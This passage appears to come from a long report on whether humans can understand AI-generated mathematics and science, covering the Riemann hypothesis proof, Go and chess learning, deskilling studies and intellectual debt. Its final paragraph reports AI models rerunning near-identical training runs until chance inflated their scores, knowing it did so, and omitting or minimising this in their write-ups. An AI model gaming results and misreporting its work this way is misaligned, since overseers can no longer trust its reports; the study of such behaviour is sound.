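The largest test of these practical limits so far began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, he published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, and admitted that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Perhaps nobody understood the whole proof on the day it appeared, including Alpöge, who had guided Claude to it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later.

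Somebody who read the code at 30 seconds a line for 2,000 hours a year would need about 71 years to finish. That figure depends as much on how Alpöge made the proof as on the mathematics in it. He first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore reports that Alpöge later called this a joke, put the real figure at 60,000 pages, and guessed that most of the material was unnecessary.

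He seems to have been right. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it is about 300,000 lines long in a readable edition and 76,000 in a compact one. He checked the compact edition with six different kernels, the small programs that do the actual checking, and all six accepted it.

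| Formal proof | Lines | Reading time at 30 seconds a line |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, original | 17 million | 71 working years |
| Riemann hypothesis, readable edition | 300,000 | 15 months |
| Riemann hypothesis, compact edition | 76,000 | 4 months |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 54 working years |

The estimated reading times for the shorter editions are probably too low, because a line of compressed code takes longer to follow. But in five days the task shrank from more than a lifetime's work to something a doctoral student could attempt.

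Mathematicians have also worked out the plan of the proof. The hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter of the zeta function lie on a single line. These zeros determine how far the primes stray from their average spacing. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it. The estimate sets an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. This limit holds throughout some stretches of the number line, and there are such stretches however far out one looks. A zero to the right of the line would make the sums exceed the limit in those stretches, so there can be none there. Every zero to the left would have a mirror image on the right, so there can be none on the left either.

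Anyone who has followed that paragraph knows how the proof is organised but not why the estimate holds. Specialists know far more, but the estimate was also the part they understood least. Rubinstein published a 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, that reduces the estimate to thirteen hypotheses in classical language and proves none of them outright. McBurnett lists a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, drafted by Claude, that states exactly which steps it takes on trust. Kevin Buzzard said in the same week, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

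The proof's breadth also makes it hard to understand. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it contained essentially all the number theory of the past 50 years, in every branch of the subject. Few people know all of those branches, so the first humans to understand the proof may be a group whose members can each explain a part.

Within ten days, the company Axiom extended the method to whole families of number systems, assuming three published theorems. Applying an idea to new cases is normally good evidence of understanding it. The evidence is weaker here because Axiom builds AI systems for mathematics, and one of them may have worked out the extension. Many people are at least interested in the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist,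 talk about it.

In early December 2026, people had the outline of the argument but not the reasons for its central step. Two weeks is too short to conclude that they will never find them. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. Alpöge predicted in the note that others would simplify the proof massively, probably at once. Both could be right, because a machine can shorten code in days, but a person still has to learn what the shorter code means.

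### What Fermat's Last Theorem shows about length

Fermat's Last Theorem, in the table's last row, shows that people can understand a proof of a theorem without reading its formal version. Hales lists it among the theorems that now have formal proofs, and Nature's *Anthropic AI 'formalizes' proof of Fermat's last theorem in just 11 days* (2026) gives the length of Claude's version as 13 million lines. Nobody will spend 54 years reading it, and nobody needs to, because specialists understand Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995 in two papers totaling about 130 pages, one of them written with Richard Taylor.

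A formal proof can therefore be too long to read even when people understand the ideas behind it well. Some of the extra length comes from earlier theorems, which Wiles could cite but a formal proof must include if the Lean library lacks them. More comes from small steps that a trained reader takes without noticing. The 17 million lines of the Riemann proof are not on their own evidence that people can't understand its ideas.

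But people wrote the Fermat code from an argument they already had, whereas they have to extract an argument from the Riemann code. Fermat's Last Theorem shows that a huge file can have a short explanation, but not that every huge file does. The four-colour theorem still lacks one after 50 years. De Toffoli and Duede called the Riemann proof an empty triumph, but they were describing it within days of its release, and people may or may not find a short explanation for it later.

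### Machine results that people have digested

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture also came unexpectedly from a machine, but people understood it much faster. The conjecture had stood for 87 years. It concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point to another point. If such a map never squashes nearby points together, a number called its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. According to the conjecture, a map with this property never sends two points to the same place, however far apart they are, and another polynomial map can undo it.

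On 20 July 2026 Alpöge announced a map in three dimensions that breaks the rule. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that the announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map. They verified it the same day in Isabelle, another proof assistant. It sends the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these three coordinates:

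- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), which a reader can confirm by hand in a few minutes.

Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* why the map still looks so improbable after that check. Its Jacobian determinant could have been a polynomial of degree 18, so 1,329 coefficients had to be zero for it to be constant. The map consists of three polynomials of degree seven or less in three variables, each with at most 120 coefficients to adjust. A blind search would almost certainly never have found it.

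Another mathematician had already explained the example in geometric terms. Tao rewrote that explanation with less specialised geometry, aiming to rely on as few coincidences as possible. He mainly replaced ordinary three-dimensional space with a curved copy of it inside five dimensions, where the map is easier to describe. He published this one day after the announcement, and said that a few remarkable coincidences remained. Even an example that fits in three lines and that anyone can check still takes work to understand, though in this case the work was short.

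The unit distance problem took more people. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows hardly faster than *n*, eventually falling below *n* raised to any fixed power greater than 1. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements in which the number exceeds one such power. OpenAI sent the proof privately to outside mathematicians, and nine of them verified it. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the outside mathematicians also wrote a 19-page companion paper, and Will Sawin later showed that the power could be 1.014. Sawin's improvement is good evidence of understanding, because he drew a result from the argument that the original proof had not stated.

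Other AI solutions have also been presented well. First Proof, an independent project, tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but never posted online. In its second batch, which used models available in late May 2026, referees judged the exposition as well as the mathematics. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that needed minor revisions at most. However, people were known to be able to solve all ten, which may not be true of an open problem.

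Results that one person obtained with similar tools can differ greatly in how easy they are to understand. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three of Alpöge's announcements by how well people had digested them. A proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, came first, with a paper that people can read. A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came second, with a paper whose general strategy was clear but whose writing still needed work. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last. The ranking matches how much human effort had gone into the writing by then, which suggests that better presentation could remove some of the difficulty.

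Quanta Magazine gives a similar example. Alpöge posted a paper of nearly 100 pages, written with Claude, that the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid called "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago then wrote a note that streamlined the arguments.

Machines may also construct arguments in ways that people find unnatural. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared human and AI proofs of propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek geometry textbook, by the earlier results each proof cited. The citations in separate AI runs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled the human ones, and human and AI proofs were more likely to differ when they were complex. Anyone who knows the *Elements* could presumably still follow the AI proofs, which are short and use familiar material. But if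 the pattern holds at the research frontier, specialists' sense of where an argument is going would help them least in the hardest proofs.

All the digested cases involve famous problems, which limits what they show. Leading mathematicians will set aside other work for an 80-year-old conjecture, but they will not do it every day. OpenAI's release of October 2026 contained 377 results. If each took nine mathematicians a month, together they would take about 283 person-years. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the text of a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) notes that the online database of Erdős's problems already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. For many of these, no expert has volunteered to check the argument, and some of the people who submitted them say they are not qualified to check it. Tao expects similar backlogs at every later stage, from writing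 up a proof to including it in textbooks.

### What chess and Go players have learned

Mathematicians chose which results to explain and how, so their successes do not show how well people learn from machines in general. Games offer more controlled evidence. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev, McGrath and colleagues (2023) tried to teach strong chess players ideas that the program AlphaZero had learned on its own. AlphaZero represents each position as a list of numbers inside a neural network. The researchers looked for patterns in those numbers that separated the lines of play it selected from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept.

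They then applied two filters. To find concepts new to people, they kept patterns more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. To find teachable concepts, they showed a second, weaker program example positions for each concept, and kept the concept only if that program then chose better moves in new positions of the same type.

In the final stage, four grandmasters solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, saw the moves AlphaZero would have played, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better on the second set than on the first. They had received no explanation in words, so they had to work out the concepts from examples. But with four players and no comparison group, practice could account for some of the gain. The experiment also shows only that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, because the teachability filter had already discarded those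 that a machine pupil could not learn.

Evidence from Go covers far more people. The program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, and professionals soon began to train with similar programs. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a strong Go program estimated the difference between the player's chance of winning after that move and after the program's own choice.

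The quality of professional moves rose markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also became more likely to try moves that nobody had played in the same position, and these new moves were better than those of earlier decades. The second finding matters more, because a player who only copied the machine would have little success on his own in unfamiliar positions. Part of the improvement may still come from memorised openings. Because the study compares periods, other changes in how professionals train could also have contributed. It also measured quality with the same kind of program the players had been studying.

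Both studies are evidence that people can learn some superhuman knowledge. They are much weaker evidence that people could learn most of what machine scientists find, because science lacks the fixed rules and quick tests of a game. A chess or Go student has to learn only what to notice, but a new scientific theory may start from objects she has never heard of. Both studies also measured whether people chose better moves, and someone can choose well without being able to explain why. Human players also remain far weaker than the programs, so even in games people have learned only part of what the machines can do.

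### Machines and people who explain

If people mainly lack time and good explanations, machines could help supply the explanations. Krenn and Champion propose a "Teacher AI", and Carter proposes a "translation layer" between machine science and its users. McBurnett describes a version for mathematics by Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They imagine AI agents distilling a vast library of machine-made results into a form people can follow, and mathematicians interpreting what the agents produce. Much of the work on the Riemann proof already resembles this, since AI systems drafted the guides that people are reading.

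In his lecture, Tao says that AI exposition is nearly perfect in grammar and formatting but tends to dwell on trivial steps and rush through the interesting ones. He also warns that as the systems improve, their writing may become too polished. In a paper by a human, an apology or an unusually careful lemma shows readers where the author struggled and where they should slow down. A polished machine proof can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones, which makes it pleasant to read but difficult to learn from. Tao recalls being frustrated by the papers of the Belgian mathematician Jean Bourgain, and says that struggling through them taught him how Bourgain thought.

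People would also need a reason to write explanations. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests that universities should reward a "motivated explanation" as they have rewarded new proofs. Grant Sanderson makes popular videos about mathematics, but the explanations he proposes rewarding may require deep expertise to follow. A proof usually starts with definitions, whereas a motivated explanation introduces a definition only after the reader has seen the problem it solves. The explanation may begin with a natural idea that turns out to be wrong, and it should make clear why anyone would have posed the theorem.

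Sanderson illustrates how little the profession rewards such work with the *Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a guide to the subject's main fields. Its editor, Timothy Gowers, spent roughly half his working time on it for about five years. Gowers said that winning the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had made him feel freer to take on such a project. A younger mathematician without a medal could hardly have given it that much time.

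Committees would have to judge these explanations, and Sanderson accepts that no program will ever check one the way Lean checks a proof. His test is to ask whether it is clear where each new idea in the explanation came from. This is a reasonable way to review a text, but it does not show whether readers have learned anything from it.

Tao proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they can convincingly show that they could give experts a clear and correct talk about it. By this test, Alpöge's proof was not ready for publication in November, although Lean had accepted it. The test is practical because mathematicians already give such talks. But a good speaker could learn a talk that a machine had written, so the questions afterwards would matter more than the talk.

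A more demanding test would measure what people can do with their understanding. Two groups of doctoral students could spend equal time on a machine's theorem, one with an explanation and the other with only the formal proof and an outline. A month later, without access to the machine, both groups would receive several versions of a key step, some of them subtly false, and would have to say which ones fail and why. They would also have to say how changing one of the theorem's assumptions affects it. For the Jacobian counterexample, researchers could ask what goes wrong if someone tries the same construction in two dimensions, where the conjecture is still open. If the students with the explanation felt more confident but did no better than the others, the explanation would have given them only the feeling of understanding.

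The explanation must also match the proof. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. Readers could have studied the written argument closely and believed that Lean had verified every step of it, when Lean had verified something else.

The checking of a human-written proof shows why the rules about machines matter in such tests. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after it was posted, people using AI models had reported problems. A group of about ninety people and their coding agents then found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed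 that the argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. They found errors faster than any journal could. Measuring how much of this the people could do themselves would require giving them a similar proof to check without the agents.

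## Does reliance on machines wear away the ability to understand?

Explanations of machine results will help only people with enough training to follow them. Researchers have always got much of that training by doing research. A doctoral student in number theory proves small lemmas, tries ideas that fail, and gradually learns which arguments are likely to work. If a machine proves the lemmas for her, she may finish her thesis sooner but know much less than her supervisor did at the same stage. A field that trained all its students this way could run short of people able to understand its results, even if every result were simple enough for a well-trained person to understand.

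Effort matters because people can do a task well without learning from it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) draws on psychologists' research on "desirable difficulties", which found that practice often teaches people more when it feels harder, because they have to recall what they know and notice and correct their mistakes. A machine that takes over this work can improve the result while reducing how much the person learns.

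Deskilling is easier to reverse in experts who have stopped practising than in beginners who never learned, because experts can often recover with practice, while beginners need a teacher. If a whole generation failed to learn, there might be no teachers left. People can also wrongly believe that they understand something, and then they see no reason to practise or learn.

### Mistaken confidence

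In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett described the danger that this mistaken confidence poses to science. They identified four roles that scientists imagine for AI. An "Oracle" reads the literature and suggests hypotheses, and a "Surrogate" produces data, for example by standing in for survey respondents. A "Quant" analyses datasets too large for humans, and an "Arbiter" judges papers and grant proposals.

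Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists who trust AI in these roles are prone to three illusions:

- **Explanatory depth.** A scientist has a model that predicts something with 97 per cent accuracy, and believes that she understands it more deeply than she does.
- **Exploratory breadth.** Scientists believe that they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that AI tools can test.
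- **Objectivity.** Scientists believe that an AI tool has no point of view, or that it represents everybody's, when it reflects its training data and its developers.

The illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand something, bears most directly on the ability to understand. In one experiment, people who were told that scientists understood a phenomenon well said they understood it better too, although nobody had explained it to them. Other studies found that people who look up explanations on the internet mistake access to information for their own knowledge. Most participants were not scientists, so it is less certain to what extent specialists make the same mistake in their own fields.

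Messeri and Crockett do not expect better AI models to dispel these illusions. They seem right about the illusion of explanatory depth, because scientists often discover that they have misunderstood something when a prediction fails, and a more accurate model's predictions fail less often.

Crockett (2026), in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, puts more of the blame on the companies that sell the tools. Crockett's laboratory uses machine learning, but Crockett opposes the "uncritical embrace" of AI and worries that scientists are handing their judgement to systems they cannot inspect. Companies do not disclose the training data for some of these systems, and they change them without notice. Crockett also says marketing leads scientists to overrate AI. The mathematical results of late 2026 weaken the complaint about overrating, at least for mathematics, but they do not make the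 systems easier to inspect.

More reliable machines could make the problem worse. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that reliable answers reduce people's incentive to understand, and that a whole community can lose understanding when its members each respond to that weaker incentive. Hila assumed that language models only pass on what people have already established, which is no longer true, but the argument about incentives does not need that assumption. A student who knows that the machine is nearly always right has little practical reason to work through a proof herself, whether a person or a machine found it.

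### Beginners who do not learn

Experiments with students and programmers show that AI can prevent learning, but does not always do so. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest, which took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some had a version that gave hints instead of solutions, and the rest had no AI.

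Fan reports that students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than the group without AI on practice problems, but 17 per cent worse on a later unaided exam. Students with the hint version did 127 per cent better in practice, with no detectable harm to their exam results. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that both chatbots helped students learn.

Adults with years of experience can also fail to learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a software library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Afterwards everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI. The programmers who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

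The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the other programmers having encountered and fixed errors themselves. This is worrying for anyone who expects humans to check the work of machines, because noticing errors is part of understanding.

Recordings of the participants' screens showed large differences among those who had the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
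|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

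These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own methods, so the more curious programmers may have asked more questions. They also received a flat fee and instructions to work as fast as they could. A researcher who needs to use a new method for the next ten years has a much stronger reason to learn it.

Other trials have found a similar split. Liu and colleagues, whose trials Fan summarises, tested 1,222 people and found that AI help reduced their later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. By contrast, Contractor and Reyes found in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked for explanations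 gained most, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they had to work without it.

Two of these trials are also evidence against a general illusion of understanding. Shen and Tamkin's participants correctly reported learning less when they had AI. Contractor and Reyes found that AI raised students' test scores without raising their estimates of their own knowledge. People who have just watched a machine do their work may know how little of it they did. The illusion is perhaps more likely when a scientist has read a fluent explanation or built a model that predicts well, and so has some grounds for feeling competent.

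### Experts who lose a skill

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after four Polish centres began using such a system for some patients. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), 19 doctors performed 795 of these colonoscopies in the three months before the system arrived and 648 in the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

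All of these doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the fall, but differences between the patients might. The later group included fewer women and more people under sedation. Although the researchers adjusted for these differences, they may have missed others. They also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much a doctor finds.

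A larger Norwegian trial, which also involved Yuichi Mori from the Polish study, did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least five millimetres was 28.3 per cent before, 26.7 per cent during and 27.2 per cent after, with no significant change. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had the system, but once it was gone they did no better than at the start, after adjustment for differences among patients.

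The Norwegian trial is stronger evidence because it compared the same doctors across planned phases, but its margin of error for the experienced doctors still includes a modest loss, from about 28 to 23 per cent. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to say much about them individually. Together, the two studies leave open whether a few months of working with AI harms an expert's ability to spot abnormalities.

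Even a clear loss of skill would not have shown that doctors understood less. Spotting a polyp takes attention and a trained eye, and a doctor who had become worse at it could still explain how polyps turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, suggests that doctors may move their attention to other parts of the job, such as inspecting the whole lining of the bowel. It calls this "skill reallocation" and compares it to the use of calculators. Losing some skills does no harm to understanding, and few mathematicians regret being slow at long division. But the loss matters if doing the task was also how people learned to judge the machine's answers.

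AI often improves people's work while they are using it. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, in which AI support raised the number of breast cancers detected from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent. Results for open-ended diagnosis are mixed. In one trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and doctors without it scored 74 per cent, although GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. In another, reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 clinicians diagnosed more accurately when they worked with an AI system designed for collaboration.

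These trials are good reasons to use AI in hospitals, but the doctors in them still had the machine. The results do not show whether a doctor who has worked this way for ten years could tell when the machine was wrong.

### From a few months to a few decades

Most of these studies lasted between an hour and a few months, but a research community renews itself over about 40 years. Suppose a field has 1,000 specialists, and each year 25 retire and 25 newly trained people replace them. If machines do so much of the training work that only half of the newcomers reach the old standard, the field has about 12 fewer full specialists after one year, which nobody would notice. It has 750 after 20 years and 500 after 40. The decline could be steeper, because some of the poorly trained newcomers would go on to train others.

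A study of working experts would therefore miss the loss for years, and a study of students can only support guesses about their later careers. People who did badly on a quiz an hour after first using a new library have plenty of time to learn it later. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference between the effects of shorter and longer use, but even a long university course is brief compared with a research career.

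Fan concludes that no existing study supports a claim in either direction about whole populations. Companies can observe millions of conversations with their AI systems, but they do not test what users can do alone. Experimenters do test this, but a typical trial has at most about a thousand people. A study of 3.2 million recorded interactions on an adaptive-learning platform comes closer. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on the problems that AI could easily do. Their scores rose in unsupervised tests but fell in supervised ones.

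Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a competitive programming website for practice and contests that does not enforce any limit on AI. Signs of heavy reliance on AI predicted smaller gains in skill among users who seemed to substitute it for practice, but not among those who seemed to combine the two. Yao inferred how users relied on AI from records of how they practised, so the study cannot establish that AI caused the difference.

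Some of these programmers also entered international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Yao's results fit the idea that the qualifying rounds admit people who have built their own skill and exclude those who have used AI instead of practising. Professional Go players, whose moves improved after superhuman programs appeared, must also play tournament games without a machine. Both groups therefore have a strong reason to learn from AI rather than rely on it. Researchers seldom face such a test, because editors do not ask whether a proof's author could have found it alone.

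The machines have also changed since these studies. The Turkish students used GPT-4 and Shen and Tamkin's programmers used GPT-4o, both of which needed detailed questions. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss of knowledge with AI agents, because some of their participants had to think hard about the task just to write a question. A student who can hand a whole research problem to an agent in one sentence has even less need to think about it. Short studies of chatbots cannot measure that effect, but the possibility is some reason to treat the existing results as low estimates for people who delegate everything.

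### Intellectual debt

The supply of trained people also determines whether anyone will ever explain the results that machines leave unexplained. In 2019 the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain called such results "intellectual debt", which builds up when people use an answer but put off finding out why it works. O'Sullivan (2026) recounts in *Intellectual Debt After Generative AI* that Zittrain adapted the idea from programming, where in 1992 Ward Cunningham had compared releasing hasty code to borrowing money. Hasty code lets a team move faster, but unless the programmers soon rewrite it, they spend hours working around its faults, much as a borrower pays interest.

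Aspirin was such a debt for most of a century, and lithium still is. Even if each debt is worth taking on, the risk grows with their number, because unexplained things can interact. Ten drugs make 45 possible pairs, and 100 drugs make 4,950. Pharmacologists who know how the drugs work can predict which pairs are dangerous. Otherwise, they have to test every pair.

O'Sullivan thinks generative AI has changed how people take on the debt. An institution once had to buy a system and decide what to ask it, so somebody chose to take on the debt. Now people take it on whenever they have a chatbot write something for them, often without noticing. A student's essay or an analyst's report is no longer fair evidence that its author understood the subject, and the same may become true of research papers. *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia* (2026) quotes the Nobel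 laureate Venki Ramakrishnan, who expects that AI agents will eventually write all the papers and that other agents will read and summarise them for humans.

O'Sullivan also discusses "cognitive debt", a term from a 2025 MIT Media Lab study. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain regions and remembered less of what they had written. The weaker connections persisted when some of them later wrote without it. The sample is small, and brain activity while writing is only indirect evidence of what someone understands.

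Cognitive debt is a person's failure to learn something, and intellectual debt is a community's failure to explain something. They are connected because a community can explain its unexplained results only if enough of its members have learned how. Pharmacologists eventually explained how aspirin works because universities had kept training pharmacologists. Unlike a financial debt, an intellectual debt has no creditor to demand repayment, so a field could put off its explanations indefinitely and might notice that it had lost the ability to supply them only when something went wrong.

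### Training people who work with machines

Several remedies change what the machine does. The hint version of the chatbot in the Turkish trial is the best tested of these for mathematics, and it needed only different instructions and safeguards, not a new model. In another approach, the person does the work and the machine assesses it. Fan reports that Kumar and colleagues tried this with 968 people practising empathetic responses, and that most of the abilities they measured improved by nearly one standard deviation. A doctoral student could likewise write her own proof and ask a machine to find the first gap in it. She would still do the part of the task that teaches her most, though the method may not work as well for number theory as for conversation.

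It is less clear whether prompts that ask people to reflect on their own thinking help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that feedback of this kind led people to hand less of their thinking to an AI assistant. But in a semester-long trial with 329 students, which Fan also describes, students who received only reflective prompts were much less likely to revise their work than students the AI told what to change. Beginners may need to hear what is wrong before they can usefully reflect on it.

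Making AI slightly harder to use might also help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once the AI was gone. A laboratory could have students write down their own attempt before they consult the AI.

Messeri and Crockett consider AI less risky when a scientist uses it for something she could do herself given enough time, such as writing a routine program. This is a sensible rule for an established scientist, but it gives a beginner little guidance because she can do little herself yet. If everyone followed it strictly, nobody could use machine proofs that no human could have found.

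Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular "AI-off" practice for doctors, with separate records of how well each doctor performs with and without AI. Nobody has yet shown that this preserves skill, and the Polish researchers call their work "hypothesis-generating" and want better trials before anyone settles on a remedy. The separate records would be useful anyway, because they would show whether doctors are losing skill. A mathematics department could do something similar by asking its members to referee an occasional paper without AI.

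Rules against AI are hard to enforce without supervision. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, about 35 per cent of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after an explicit warning. The researchers got reliable results only after switching recruitment platforms and recording participants' screens. Few supervisors would want to watch their doctoral students that closely for five years. But many universities already end a doctorate with an oral examination, where examiners can question the candidate without AI present.

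## Who chooses the questions?

A researcher can keep all her skills and still lose the choice of what to use them on. People make that choice at several levels. A government decides to fund cancer research, a laboratory head picks a protein to study, and a doctoral student decides which experiment to run next. At the end of 2026, machines make many of the small choices, such as which lemma to try first or which settings to test. In the main examples of machine research from that year, people still made the large choices, either by setting the task or by having posed the problem years earlier.

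Humans could lose the choice of research questions in three ways. Machines could start choosing them. Scientists could keep choosing but drift towards questions that AI tools handle well, without anyone deciding that science should go that way. Or the few companies that own the strongest machines could choose for everyone. In that case, some humans would still direct research, but nearly everyone would have lost the ability to do so.

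### What AI agents do with an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is receiving data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and further credit for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then reviewed the result as they would a conference submission.

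The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented computers that kept crashing. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first hypotheses closely resembled those of the human researchers, so they could think of sensible things to investigate within a topic. They did worse at deciding which hypotheses deserved more work. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tested a few possible warning signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called a "proof by example" fallacy. Each agent spent less than half of its credit for running the model.

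The agents could also consult AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised. But the reviewers listed the fatal objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally serious, mostly adding caveats to their claims instead of changing the research. Telling a fatal objection from a minor one takes much the same judgement as telling an important question from a trivial one, so this failure bears directly on whether machines could choose questions well.

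Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew an AI system had written what they were reading, and may have preferred their own approach. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, set a task with a more exact measure of success. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe asking two models to invent a new method of post-training, the further training a language model receives after learning from a large body of text. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent method devised by humans, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither of the two models had seen the paper that introduced that method.

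GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15 per cent after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Even that small gain seems to have come from methods it already had access to. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their records show that they knew this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up omitted the reruns, and Fable 5's covered them briefly, for only some of the measures.

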